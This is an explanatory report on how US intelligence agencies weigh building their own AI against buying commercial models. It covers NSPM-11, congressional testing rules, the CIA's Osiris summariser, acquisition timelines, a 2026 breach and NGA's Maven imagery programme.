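# How US intelligence agencies balance in-house AI development against commercial models

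## What can an intelligence agency build or buy, and which does US policy prefer?

The US Intelligence Community consists of 18 government organisations that collect and analyse intelligence. They include the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), which recruits human sources and writes analysis for the President; the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications; and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which works from maps and satellite images. These agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to translate, search, label and summarise material that arrives faster than their staff can read or watch it. They have built some of that AI themselves and got the rest from companies. Since June 2026, presidential policy has made commercial or open-source technology the default, with government-built AI reserved for cases where security or the mission rules out a commercial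 product.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the 18 organisations and sets common policy. According to ODNI's *Leadership* page, its Director heads the Intelligence Community, advises the President on intelligence and oversees the National Intelligence Program, which funds much of the agencies' work. The Director does not run the agencies day to day. Jay Clayton, who became Director on 3 August 2026, told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (2026) that ODNI's role over the CIA is "broad oversight and management", while the CIA supplies operational and analytical leadership. The NSA and NGA are part of the Pentagon. A Director who wants agencies to build less can set common rules and buy shared tools, but cannot simply take over their purchasing.

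### The layers of the choice

An agency chooses separately whether to build or buy each layer of an AI system. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the directive now in force, lists these layers as the "AI technology stack": hardware and cloud services, data pipelines and labelling systems, models, security measures, and applications. The memorandum covers testing elsewhere, but testing is also part of the choice, because an agency can run its own tests on a system even if it rents every other part.

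A chatbot for analysts, a kind of tool the CIA already has in Osiris, shows how the layers come apart.

| Layer | Its part in the chatbot | If the agency rents or buys | If the agency builds or owns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing infrastructure | The servers and chips it runs on | Capacity in a classified cloud, a company's data centres for secret work | A government data centre |
| Model | The trained system that composes answers | A company's model under licence | A model the agency trained, or a downloaded open-weight model it modified |
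| Data and labels | The reports it searches and the tags on them | Commercial data, contractors who do the tagging | The agency's own reporting, tagged by its analysts |
| Application | The screen, the search and the access controls | A company's packaged assistant | Software from the agency's own programmers |
| Testing | Trial questions with known answers, checks for errors and leaks | The supplier's scores, or an outside evaluator's | The agency's own trials on classified material |

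An agency might rent the servers, license the model and write the application itself. When an analyst asks about a port, the application searches the agency reports that the analyst is allowed to read and passes the best passages to the model with the question. The model drafts an answer, which the application shows with links to the reports. If the company withdraws the model, the agency can connect another to the same application, but it has to test again because instructions tuned to one model may work badly on the next. If the agency had bought the whole assistant from one supplier and that supplier withdrew it, the agency would lose the interface and the search as well as the model.

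The Pentagon's GenAI.mil, a general-purpose AI site rather than an intelligence tool, follows the mixed pattern. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, reported that the site began with Google's Gemini and that xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT would follow with the "exact same user experience". The Defense Intelligence Agency, which serves military commanders, started a 90-day sprint in 2026 to build an AI platform for its whole workforce. *Maj. Gen. Robert Kinney on DIA's AI Sprint, MCP Adoption* (Edwards, 2026) also reports that the agency adopted the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to data and software tools. Using a common standard makes it easier to change the model. Officials may well call such a platform agency-built even when companies supply every model inside it, so anyone assessing a claim of "in-house AI" needs to ask whether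 it covers the models or only the platform.

Agencies chose to rent computing infrastructure, the bottom layer of an AI system, well before chatbots arrived. The CIA set the precedent with its 2013 contract for cloud computing from Amazon Web Services. Nextgov's *US spy chief wants intel community to get away from building its own tech* (2025) reports that Amazon has since supplied both the CIA and the NSA with "enormous systems to store and exchange information in classified spaces". ODNI said in a 2026 statement that it and the Pentagon now share classified commercial data centres and that this had halved costs.

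An agency has less choice at the model layer than the table implies. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, makes this case in one of the two essays by Nguyen and Horowitz in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*. Nguyen writes that cloud companies built the computing, AI laboratories built the models, and the government is a large customer for a technology it "cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". That applies to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. An agency can still train a small model for one narrow job, such as finding a type of vehicle in satellite images. According to Nguyen, the government can also keep the means of checking what it buys: independent evaluation, standard test methods, a test range and the staff to run them.

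### What the Directors have said

The agencies have long written their own tools. Nextgov cites two that leaks made public: XKeyscore, the NSA's internal program for storing and searching internet traffic, and a set of CIA hacking tools developed largely by the agency's Embedded Development Branch. Contractors worked alongside such efforts for at least two decades, so an "in-house" tool was often one that the government designed and contractors helped build.

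Avril Haines, President Biden's Director of National Intelligence, said in 2024 that the private sector "increasingly possesses certain unique and specialized talent, knowledge and capabilities" that government lacks. Her successor, Tulsi Gabbard, turned this dependence into a preference for commercial technology. During Gabbard's confirmation in early 2025, a member of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence asked how the National Counterterrorism Center, part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, divided its software spending between tools it built and commercial ones, and Gabbard agreed to supply the figures.

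Gabbard gave the fullest public statement of the policy on 10 June 2025, at Amazon Web Services' conference in Washington. She wanted the government to stop trying to build its own technology, because "it's really not what the government is best at doing", and to concentrate on "buying and purchasing solutions wherever we can". ODNI's *DNI Transcript at AWS Summit* (2025) also records that the Intelligence Community had put a chatbot into use across its agencies. Gabbard called the ability to run AI applications in top-secret clouds "a game changer", and suggested that ODNI could save money by buying tools once for all 18 organisations. But ODNI would still support "unique and specific tools" for agencies such as NGA and the National Reconnaissance Office, which operates spy satellites.

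Gabbard made these remarks to a supplier's audience, with an Amazon vice-president asking the questions, and they were not binding. She gave one productivity figure, saying that 10,000 hours of media content had once taken eight people 48 hours to comb through and now took one person one hour. Eight people working 48 hours each make 384 hours of labour, far too few to play 10,000 hours of recordings at normal speed, so the older method must already have involved skimming, sampling or software. Gabbard did not explain how either time was measured.

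Written policy came more slowly. Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies' AI adoption* (2026) reported in March, nine months after the Amazon event, that ODNI was still drafting the framework and standards. Gabbard resigned in late May, effective 19 June, according to the Washington Examiner's *What to know about Jay Clayton, Trump's new pick for intelligence chief* (2026).

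### Memorandum 11

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on 5 June 2026. Under section 2(b), national security agencies "shall adapt commercial or open-source AI technologies" from a range of suppliers. Where a commercial product is "not appropriate due to security or mission limitations", they may use AI customised by a company or their own staff, or develop their own. They should then share the result with other agencies where possible.

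The difference between "shall" and "may" sets the order of preference. As grounds for the exception for internal development, the memorandum mentions only security and mission, which is narrower than some summaries suggest. Small Wars Journal (2026), for instance, describes internal development as the course "where commercial solutions fall short", which could also cover price or mediocre performance. Under the memorandum, an agency that only expected to build a tool more cheaply would have to argue that the commercial version failed its mission. That may not be hard, since the memorandum does not define "mission limitations" and section 2(b) names no official who must approve the exception.

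The policy is also ambiguous about customising. Adapting a commercial or open-source model is the default, yet "internally customized" AI is listed among the exceptions. An agency that puts its own search software around a licensed model is surely adapting it. An agency that downloads an open-weight model and retrains it on years of classified reports could call the work either adaptation or internal customisation.

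Section 4(a) of the memorandum is meant to speed up the adoption of AI models. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reported a growing view inside the White House that security agencies were adopting frontier models too slowly. An analyst may have a better chatbot on a phone at home than on the secure computer at work, which the memorandum calls the "capability gap" between the public and the national security workforce. The Director of National Intelligence, the Pentagon and the heads of agencies with intelligence arms had 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to revise their procurement processes so they could quickly bring in the most advanced models from multiple vendors. The memorandum did not require them to have any particular model running by that date.

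By the same date, under section 4(f), ODNI, the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the NSA's director were to start joint exchanges for data and models, which staff could reach from several separate secure networks. If one agency had tuned a model to read shipping records, another could take a copy instead of paying for the work again. Such an exchange would favour in-house development a little, because it spreads the cost of a government-built model over more users. The policy also leaves room for agencies to build infrastructure, since section 4(b) calls for a roadmap, due on 3 September, that should include commissioning high-security AI computing facilities. Other clauses limit a supplier's power to switch off or alter a system and provide for ending contracts with companies that repeatedly resist the policy.

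Whether the agencies met the October deadline is unclear. Neither section 4(a) nor section 4(f) requires them to publish anything, so the lack of an announcement is weak evidence that they missed it. Clayton inherited the task with two months left. His written answers after the confirmation hearing, in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Post-Hearing Questions for the Record for Walter Clayton* (2026), discuss AI only in relation to foreign adversaries and data centres. In early October Trump also put him in charge of a federal AI task force, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead...* (2026). Gold's *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (2026) reports that the group is concentrating on how existing law can make AI companies behave responsibly, which is a separate question from what spy agencies should buy.

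The CIA has opened an Office of Corporate Partnerships as a single point of contact for companies, and the NSA plans an AI centre that is expected to be fully operational in January 2027. *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) presents both as responses to the memorandum. That causal link is plausible but not established, because the article relies on the CIA director's announcement for the office and on anonymous sources for the NSA centre, and it also promotes a trade conference on the same theme.

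### Testing a public model on a secret network

Congress had attached conditions to commercial models before Trump signed the memorandum. The intelligence authorisation act for fiscal 2023 required the Director of National Intelligence to set AI policies for the Intelligence Community. Section 6603 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*, requires the Director to apply those policies "to the greatest extent possible" to AI models "generally available to the public and hosted in classified environments". That description covers the licensed model in the analysts' chatbot. An agency therefore cannot treat a model as exempt just because it is available to the public.

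The Intelligence Community's chief AI officer, or another official the Director picks, must also write testing standards in proportion to risk. The standards must cover performance, safety, fairness, lawfulness and several other qualities, across common uses such as machine translation and finding objects in images. The same official must work with the agencies' own AI chiefs to set standards for a secure computing environment where agencies can test models before acquiring them. For the chatbot, that would mean trying a company's model on realistic classified questions before signing a contract, instead of relying on the company's scores from public tests.

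The section sets no deadline for the standards and no pass mark, and it does not forbid buying a model that tests badly. It also leaves open whether a version that a company makes only for government customers counts as "generally available to the public". On political bias, the section states only that nothing in the new provisions authorises an intelligence officer to direct vendors to favour a viewpoint. This is weaker than a prohibition, which is how AGORA, an archive of AI laws, summarises it.

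Section 5(f) of Memorandum 11 required the Pentagon, acting through the NSA's director, and ODNI to submit standard test methods by 3 October. This requirement is broadly consistent with the statute but harder to reconcile with the memorandum's section 4(a), because careful tests on classified material take time and frontier models go out of date within months. Analysts will receive outdated models if the standards are slow to apply, but if officials waive them for speed, the government gives up testing, the layer where it has the most control.

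### The 2024 memorandum and the civil-liberties dispute

Memorandum 11 replaced National Security Memorandum 25, which Biden signed in October 2024. The older document also aimed at wider use of AI. Its full title, as listed in ETO AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, mentions both "harnessing" AI for national security objectives and fostering its safety and trustworthiness. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, writes in the second essay of *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right* that there is "more continuity than change" between the two in actual policy. The White House disagrees. In the fact sheet issued with the new memorandum, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, it blames the Biden document for "ideological mandates" and for dependence on single vendors.

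The clearest differences are in testing and rights. Nguyen writes that Biden's approach sent frontier models to a civilian standards body for voluntary testing, while Trump's moves the work into the national security agencies and makes assurance a term of the contract. Biden's memorandum also came with a framework that banned some uses of AI, singled out "high-impact" uses for extra scrutiny and set minimum risk-management practices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, objected to the loss of that framework in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). It argued that the new memorandum pays "lip service" to constitutional rights and gives agencies little idea how to protect them. EPIC also objected to references to the privacy of "American citizens", since the protections extend to noncitizens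 in the United States.

Four days before EPIC's criticism, the administration called civil liberties "non-negotiable" in the fact sheet. It said that the government will never use AI for unlawful surveillance of Americans, and that commanders and agency heads remain accountable for keeping to that.

EPIC has the stronger argument about detail, judging by the published text. Biden's framework identified which uses needed further review, which a programme manager cannot learn from a promise to obey the law. The comparison is incomplete because some of the missing rules may be in the separate AI governance policy and classified annex that section 3 called for by 3 September 2026. The memorandum is inconsistent about citizenship. The paragraph that refers to citizens' privacy also requires AI use to respect the Constitution's protections, without limiting that requirement to citizens.

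An agency that buys a model still has this problem, because it controls which files the model is connected to. The same licensed chatbot can summarise foreign newspapers or Americans' messages. Nguyen thinks the memorandum leaves open whether the laboratory, the executive, the courts or Congress decides what counts as unlawful surveillance, and wants Congress to write the answer into law.

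## Which AI tools has the CIA built, and what does it take from companies?

The CIA builds its own AI applications, but Osiris, the one it has discussed most, uses models from companies. Osiris is a summariser and chatbot for open-source intelligence, which is drawn from material that anyone can read or buy. Officials have disclosed far less about AI on the agency's classified networks. Most public information about the CIA's AI comes from officials' interviews and speeches, and there are no public contracts or technical documents to check them against.

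### Osiris

Osiris came out of the Open Source Enterprise, the CIA division that collects public and commercially available information for the whole Intelligence Community. Randy Nixon, the division's director, described the upcoming tool to Bloomberg in September 2023. He said it was needed because sources had multiplied from newspapers and radio to the internet and "big data", and his staff now had to find "the needles in the needle field". According to *CIA Builds Own ChaptGPT Style AI Tool in Rivalry With China* (Martin and Manson, 2023), the tool would group related items, summarise them and show users the original source. Analysts could then ask it questions by chat and get answers that were "also sourced". All 18 intelligence agencies would have access, but policymakers and the public would not. Bloomberg did not name the tool, but later descriptions of Osiris match it closely enough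 to leave little doubt that they are the same.

Bajak (2024) reported for the Associated Press, in *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT*, that thousands of analysts across the 18 agencies were using Osiris by May 2024. It wrote annotated summaries, and analysts used its chatbot to get more detail. Jennifer Ewbank, who ran the CIA's digital directorate until early 2024, adds in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the U.S. Intelligence Community* that other AI tools process the material before the language model summarises it, and that the system builds on decades of data curated by specialists. She stresses that Osiris "does not produce analytic products", so an analyst still has to write the assessment.

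The CIA has not disclosed whose models Osiris runs on. Nand Mulchandani, the agency's first chief technology officer, told Bajak that Osiris used several models from various commercial providers, but would not name them. Ewbank mentions only "a large language model", which may be shorthand or describe an earlier version. The public accounts also omit where the models run, what the system costs and how often its summaries are wrong. In 2023 the CIA did not tell Bloomberg how it would keep information from leaking onto the open internet.

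Osiris is usually described as "CIA-developed", which is accurate for the application and the preparation of the data. Companies supply the models and some of the data, because the Intelligence Community counts anything for sale as open source, even if only governments can buy it. This includes mobile phone location records, and ODNI has flagged the trade in them as a privacy concern. Nixon told Martin and Manson that the only limit on the growth of collection was "how much things cost".

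In 2019 the Defense Intelligence Agency hired Rhombus Power, a Silicon Valley firm, to collect and analyse data on Chinese fentanyl trafficking. The firm used generative AI to write evidence summaries. According to Bajak, the operation found twice as many companies engaged in suspicious commerce as human analysts working alone had found, and 400% more people. Rhombus Power delivered the analysis along with the software, whereas the CIA's own division kept control of Osiris's sources and the interface analysts use to see them.

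### How a chatbot can cite its sources

A language model on its own generates answers from patterns in its training data, and it can invent plausible-sounding facts and sources. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, the design already described for an analysts' chatbot, in which the system searches for relevant documents and then uses them to answer.

1. The software cuts each document into passages, often a few hundred words long. A separate, smaller model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar vectors.
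2. When an analyst asks a question, the software turns it into a vector too and compares it with the stored ones. A common measure is cosine similarity, (q · p) / (|q| |p|), where q is the question's vector and p the passage's. It equals 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.
3. The highest-scoring passages go to the language model with an instruction to use nothing else and to mark which one supports each statement. Those marks become the links.

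Suppose an analyst asks whether a port has reopened. The software scores a notice from the port authority 0.82, a shipping newspaper 0.74 and a local radio transcript 0.41, and passes the top two to the chatbot. If only the radio transcript mentions that the port closed again last night, the chatbot will give a wrong answer with two genuine links. The model can also misread a passage it cites, so someone still has to check the linked source.

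The government technology publication MeriTalk reports that Israel Soong, deputy director of the CIA's Office of AI, said the agency is adding retrieval-augmented generation to analysts' daily workflows. Soong did not say that Osiris uses the technique, and it could produce sourced summaries in other ways, such as by summarising a fixed batch of articles and listing them underneath.

Retrieval also affects what an agency needs to build. John Beieler, then ODNI's AI lead, told Bajak that nobody could guarantee that a trained model had forgotten a specific piece of information. But an agency can delete a document from a search index or hide it from users who lack permission. Mulchandani said that the CIA keeps many sets of data apart for legal rather than security reasons. An agency with such rules has good reason to write its own search and access controls, even if it doesn't want to train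 a model.

### From one chatbot to hundreds of projects

The CIA used AI well before Osiris. Linda Weissgold, who retired as the CIA's deputy director for analysis in 2023, told Bajak that algorithms were already translating text and alerting analysts at home to developments. The alerts could not describe classified events, so analysts learned only that they needed to come in and look at something.

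Mulchandani explained the agency's reasoning on generative AI in a May 2024 interview, *Ex-tech CEO who now manages AI for the CIA* (Bajak, 2024). He compared the models to a "crazy, drunk friend" who may jolt a person out of a familiar line of thought but should not design an aeroplane. Summarising was the main use, because no open-source analyst could read everything that came in each day. He called Osiris "an absolute home run" and said it was the only large-language-model tool the agency had disclosed.

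Mulchandani said that "we are not tying our boat to a specific set of LLMs" or vendors. The CIA was evaluating and using nearly all the leading models, commercial and open-source. His reason was that each new release overtook the last, so an agency committed to one laboratory would soon have second-best tools. That argument works only if the agency can switch models easily, which is another reason to own the application.

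Soong has described a much larger operation, with hundreds of AI projects, an AI literacy programme that has reached thousands of officers, a chatbot, a model repository, and partnerships with four major cloud providers that bring in frontier models. A model repository is usually a library of approved models that different teams can use, with a record of each version. It is unclear from MeriTalk's account whether the CIA's repository holds models that the agency trained itself, or whether the chatbot is separate from Osiris. Soong also wants to eliminate redundant projects, which suggests that some CIA teams may have built or bought the same thing twice.

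The CIA is also working on smaller models for officers in remote or hostile places with little or no connection. These models have to run on equipment the officer carries or keeps nearby, so the agency would need its own copies, either of open-weight models or of models licensed for offline use. Soong did not mention training one from scratch.

Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said in April 2026 that the agency had run more than 300 AI projects the year before and had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Both claims are hard to interpret, because a project could be anything from a weekend experiment to a system with thousands of users, and a CIA "report" can be raw information from a source as well as finished analysis. In Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, Ellis does not explain how much of the report's text a person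 rewrote or which model produced it.

Ellis also announced AI "coworkers" inside the agency's analytics platforms. They would help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and check drafts against the CIA's standards for analytic writing. Key judgments are the main conclusions of an assessment, so drafting them is hard to separate from thinking, though Ellis promised that the tools "won't do the thinking for our analysts". The coworkers' role goes well beyond the one Ewbank gave Osiris. Within a decade, Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps by themselves. He defended the use of several suppliers by arguing that no single company should be able to constrain what the agency does with AI, an argument Mulchandani had not made in 2024.

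Two years earlier, in an in-house CIA journal, former defence intelligence officer Zachery Tyson Brown had objected to fast adoption. He compared analysis to a jigsaw puzzle in which an opponent steals pieces and slips in others from a different puzzle. Sourced answers do not solve this problem, because a chatbot can accurately summarise and link to five articles that a foreign service planted. Mulchandani's answer was that the human analyst has "primacy" and that judging sources stays a human job, but this answer grows weaker as the software writes more of the draft.

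### Six months to buy, ten days to switch on

The CIA has also tried to buy technology faster. On 9 February 2026, Director John Ratcliffe announced an acquisition framework with central vetting of vendors and a simpler process for authorising information technology. In its press release, the CIA (2026) promised to cut the time between defining a need and getting authority to operate the product, but gave no figures. Memorandum 11, which made commercial technology the default, came almost four months later, so it cannot have prompted the framework.

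At Amazon Web Services' summit in Washington on 30 June, Ratcliffe said that before he took office, the CIA took "as long as 24 months" on average to acquire a new piece of technology for the whole agency, and then at least nine more months to assess its security. The agency's goal is to complete most acquisitions within six months, according to the prepared text, CIA's *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (2026).

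| Step | Stated time | What the clock covers |
|---|---|---|
| Buying, before 2025 | Up to 24 months | Acquiring new technology for the whole agency |
| Security assessment, before 2025 | At least 9 months more | Review after the purchase |
| Goal in 2026 | Within 6 months | "Most acquisitions" |
| Some new AI models | 7 to 10 days | From a model's release to its availability to CIA users |

The stages of the old process add up to 33 months, close to the "three years or more" that Ratcliffe said it often took. If the six-month goal includes the security assessment, the CIA wants to cut the total by about four-fifths. If it covers only the purchase, the CIA wants to cut that stage by three-quarters, and the assessment would take additional time. The February release implies that the goal includes the assessment, since it counts the time until the product has authority to operate, but Ratcliffe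 spoke only of acquisitions.

He also cited nearly 400 acquisitions "in just 6 months", which he said would once have taken several years. If "several" means three to five, the CIA is now buying six to ten times as fast as before. But that total doesn't show how long each purchase took, and Ratcliffe did not give a typical duration or say how many involved AI. Only 141 days passed between the announcement and the speech, so the six-month count must include purchases from before the public launch. No purchase begun after the launch had been under way for six months, so none could yet have missed the target. FedScoop's *CIA restructures tech, acquisition offices for the age of AI* reported that the framework was already delivering on the goal, but in the prepared text Ratcliffe claimed only to be "moving towards" it.

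Soong's seven to ten days looks impossible beside these figures, even allowing for the words "in some cases". The most likely explanation is that the CIA does not buy each new model separately, though this is an inference and officials have not stated it explicitly. The agency has already signed contracts with the four cloud providers and approved their services for its networks. When a provider adds a model to an approved service, the agency may need only a short check before switching it on. If so, the long purchase happened once, years earlier, and Soong's figure measures the time an update takes. He might also have been counting models on unclassified systems, or open-weight models that staff can download.

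If the inference is right, the CIA gets new models fastest from the companies it already pays. A laboratory whose model is on none of the four clouds would face the six-month process, while a rival's model on one of them would arrive in days. At the same summit, Amazon gave intelligence agencies another reason to use its cloud by offering up to $1 billion in credits through October 2030 for moving work there from their own data centres. Amazon says the CIA plans to use the offer. A week or so also leaves the agency little time to test a model on classified questions before analysts depend on it.

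Officials' attitude to that risk has changed since 2024, when Beieler warned against deploying a model quickly and discovering "two or three years from now" that it behaved in ways nobody had anticipated. Ratcliffe told the Amazon audience that the CIA would experiment and adjust as it went, because it could not wait for a "risk-free approach". The difference may be partly because Beieler spoke for ODNI and Ratcliffe for the CIA.

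### Who looks after Osiris now?

The Open Source Enterprise, the CIA division that made Osiris, took its present name on 1 October 2015, according to FAS's *Open Source Center (OSC) Becomes Open Source Enterprise (OSE)*. The CIA created its Directorate of Digital Innovation the same day. In October 2024, the CIA's *Intelligence in a Digital World* still listed open-source intelligence among that directorate's responsibilities, alongside AI, data and cyber operations. Open-source specialists and AI engineers thus worked under the same directorate head while Osiris was being developed.

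The CIA has since broken up this arrangement. Its Center for Cyber Intelligence left the directorate in October 2025 and began reporting directly to Ratcliffe, as The Record's *CIA director quietly elevated agency's cyber espionage division* revealed in 2026. In June 2026, Ratcliffe announced that a Directorate of Mission Systems, focused on cybersecurity, data and infrastructure, had replaced the old directorate. The new directorate has no open-source duties, and Ratcliffe did not say where those had moved.

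The unit could have moved elsewhere in the CIA or to ODNI. It has moved within and between the two repeatedly, according to *The IC’s New OSINT Strategy Gets the Basics Right*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The unit's location matters for an in-house tool because someone has to keep fixing it, testing new models in it and paying for its data. A company's support contract survives a reorganisation of the customer, but a government team's programmers may end up in a different directorate from the people who know the sources.

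### The November 2026 breach

On 24 November 2026 the New York Times reported that hackers had broken into an unclassified network that the CIA and ODNI use to analyse open-source intelligence. Osiris handles the same kind of material, but none of the reports names the network or mentions an AI tool, so there is no basis for identifying the network as Osiris.

The details come from anonymous sources. One told the Associated Press that the breach involved no classified information and that the agency had resolved it (*An unclassified CIA system was breached in a cyberattack, AP source says*, 2026). A source also told Starks that the exposure was limited and that no other systems were at risk (*Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*, 2026). But *CIA hacked in cybersecurity breech* (Backus and Miller, 2026) cites a Times report that investigators believed the breach had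 exposed information at other agencies too. The CIA declined to comment to Starks, and the reports did not identify the attackers or the information they obtained.

Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress told Starks that such a system is worth attacking because analysts' searches show which subjects US intelligence is following and where its blind spots are, even though the articles and satellite images in it are not secret. Open-source networks are also hard to defend because they have to stay connected to the public internet. A chatbot would probably make a breach more damaging, since analysts type full questions and follow-ups into it rather than the few keywords they give a search engine. That record of questions is sensitive whether the agency wrote the application or bought it, and if a company's servers run the model, the questions also pass through those servers.

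## What do the NGA and the NSA keep in government hands when companies make the models?

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency runs a computer-vision programme called NGA Maven, whose models find and label objects in satellite images and drone video. The agency's own analysts check the results, and it tests the models itself. Companies supply labelling services and AI technology, and Palantir, a data-analysis firm, sells the best-known software for viewing the results. Osiris is roughly the reverse, because the CIA wrote the application and got the models from companies. The National Security Agency has disclosed much less about its own tools. Its public statements are mostly about protecting AI systems and, since June 2026, about judging which companies' models are dangerously good at hacking.

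### How Project Maven came apart

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to detect, tag and track objects in surveillance footage. Around 2022 it began dividing the work between NGA and its own Chief Digital and AI Office, with some duties going to the under secretary for intelligence, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2*. Demarest (2022) reported delays in the transition that October in *Pentagon's Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*. NGA took over the imagery part in January 2023.

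On 7 November 2023, NGA Maven became a program of record, which is a Pentagon programme with its own continuing budget line and formal requirements. NGA had spent nine months on the requirements, paperwork and approvals, according to its statement in Defense Daily's *Project Maven Transitions to Program of Record* (2023).

Since then, "Maven" has referred to two things. NGA Maven produces detections, such as "tanker, at these coordinates". The Maven Smart System is Palantir's commercial software, which puts those detections on a shared map with other military data, including troop records and supplies. It can also track targets and recommend weapons to use against them. Officials often call either one just "Maven".

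### From an image to a label and back

Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, NGA's director until 2025, explained why the work is difficult in an interview with The Cipher Brief. A traveller's face fills about 80% of the picture at an automated passport gate, while the object NGA is looking for fills about 0.02% and may have been deliberately hidden. In an image of 10,000 by 10,000 pixels, 0.02% is a patch roughly 140 pixels square.

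The work runs in a loop:

1. **People label imagery.** A labeller typically draws a box around each object and records what it is. NGA planned to pay contractors for much of this. Its own analysts contribute too, because the agency is converting the structured notes they already keep on what they see into labels.
2. **Developers train a model.** The model guesses where the objects are, the training software compares the guesses with the human labels, and it adjusts the model to reduce the errors. Government and industry both appear to take part, in proportions that NGA has not made clear.
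3. **NGA runs new images through the model.** This step is called inference. For each object it finds, a detection model usually gives a box, a type and a confidence score.
4. **Detections go to analysts and military users.** Government staff judge whether the object is what the model says it is. They may do so in software that a company wrote.
5. **Corrections return as labels.** If an analyst finds that a "patrol boat" is a fishing boat, the corrected image can join the training set. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists "increasing analyst feedback to models" as an aim, so many corrections probably still go to waste.

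It is hardest to tell whether NGA or companies carry out the second step. Whitworth said "we train models", and his predecessor promised in 2022 that NGA would supply experts to train the machine and evaluate it. But Breaking Defense's *NGA making ‘significant advances’ months into AI-focused Project Maven takeover* (2023) quotes an April 2023 NGA solicitation referring to an effort that "adapts, prototypes, and integrates commercial AI technology". NGA's description of the programme does not name any model makers.

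Secrecy also limits how much training a company can do on its own premises. James Mazol, a deputy under secretary of defence, said in September 2026 that the Pentagon cannot train a model on classified data in commercial data centres, presumably meaning those not built for secret work. Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that Mazol wants Congress to fund government-owned data centres run by contractors.

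NGA planned to ask industry for data labelling worth more than $700 million. The agency's website repeats a press comparison with the $800 million spent worldwide on data labelling two years earlier. The comparison exaggerates NGA's share, because the agency's spending would probably be spread over several years, while the worldwide figure covers one.

Control of the labels and the tests matters because every detection model trades missed objects against false alarms. Suppose a batch of images contains 100 missile launchers, and the model flags 120 objects, of which 90 are launchers. It has found 90% of the launchers, and 75% of its alerts are correct. If NGA lowers the confidence score needed for an alert, the model will find more launchers but also raise more false alarms, which waste analysts' time. The right setting depends on whether the user is watching for a surprise attack or choosing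 a bombing target, and a supplier is in no position to decide that. NGA says it has helped military commands by improving its models "to meet or exceed human detection", but its website gives no test results.

### Which Maven do the figures describe?

MeriTalk (2025) reported in May that "Maven" had over 20,000 active users across more than 35 software tools. The Maven Smart System is a single product, so the figure probably counts everyone who received NGA Maven's detections through any of those tools. Because the article also covers Palantir's contracts, readers could easily credit all 20,000 users to Palantir. Mazol's figures from September 2026 are for the Maven Smart System, although he too said only "Maven".

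| Figure | Date | What it most likely describes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay cut by 80% in a year | About 2025 | NGA Maven | The Cipher Brief |
| Over 20,000 users in more than 35 tools | May 2025 | NGA Maven's detections | MeriTalk |
| $28 million contract to give more NGA analysts access | May 2025 | Maven Smart System | MeriTalk |
| Contract ceiling raised by $795 million to about $1.3 billion | May 2025 | Maven Smart System | MeriTalk |
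| About 50,000 users, rising to over 100,000 | January to September 2026 | Maven Smart System | Harper |

The two counts probably measure different things, so they don't show that Maven grew fivefold between May 2025 and September 2026. The 80% figure is also hard to interpret. Whitworth was describing a cut in the time NGA takes to run inference at the unclassified level, but he gave no starting time, so the cut could have been from ten hours to two or from ten minutes to two.

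Whitworth said that Army leaders wanted units to use the detections to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. That is one decision every 3.6 seconds, or one every 72 seconds for each person if 20 people shared the work. Cameron Stanley, who heads the Pentagon's AI office, said that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the 2026 war with Iran, or about 340 a day. Neither official gave an error rate, so these figures don't show how accurate the work is.

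The pressure on analysts will grow. Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp (2026), who now directs NGA, told Congress in April that the volume of data the agency takes in would more than triple by fiscal 2032, which means growth of at least 20% a year over six years. She promised in Breaking Defense's *AI ‘blueprint’ coming soon to NGA to help ‘operationalize’ GEOINT* (2026) that humans would stay "in the loop on decisions that matter the most", which leaves NGA free to automate decisions it considers less important.

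### The March 2026 memo

Until 2026, NGA also had a good deal of power over Palantir's Maven Smart System. Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ended that arrangement in a 9 March memo ordering the Pentagon to make the system its own program of record by the end of September. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* reports almost two dozen instructions in the memo. Administration, oversight and support were to move from NGA to a program office inside the Pentagon's AI office, and the contracts to an existing Army agreement.

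NGA also had to give up its role as authorising official for the Maven Smart System and the commercial cloud it runs on. An authorising official accepts a system's security risks and decides whether it may run on a network. Feinberg gave that role to the Pentagon's research and engineering branch.

The instructions DefenseScoop describes concern the Maven Smart System and leave the labels, vision models and detections with NGA. Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book on Project Maven, told DefenseScoop that, going by the memo's wording, "nothing would change" for NGA's Maven, though she planned to check. NGA referred questions about the handover to the Pentagon, which declined to answer, citing operational security. If Manson is right, NGA still makes the detections but no longer has a say in whether the main software for displaying them is safe to use.

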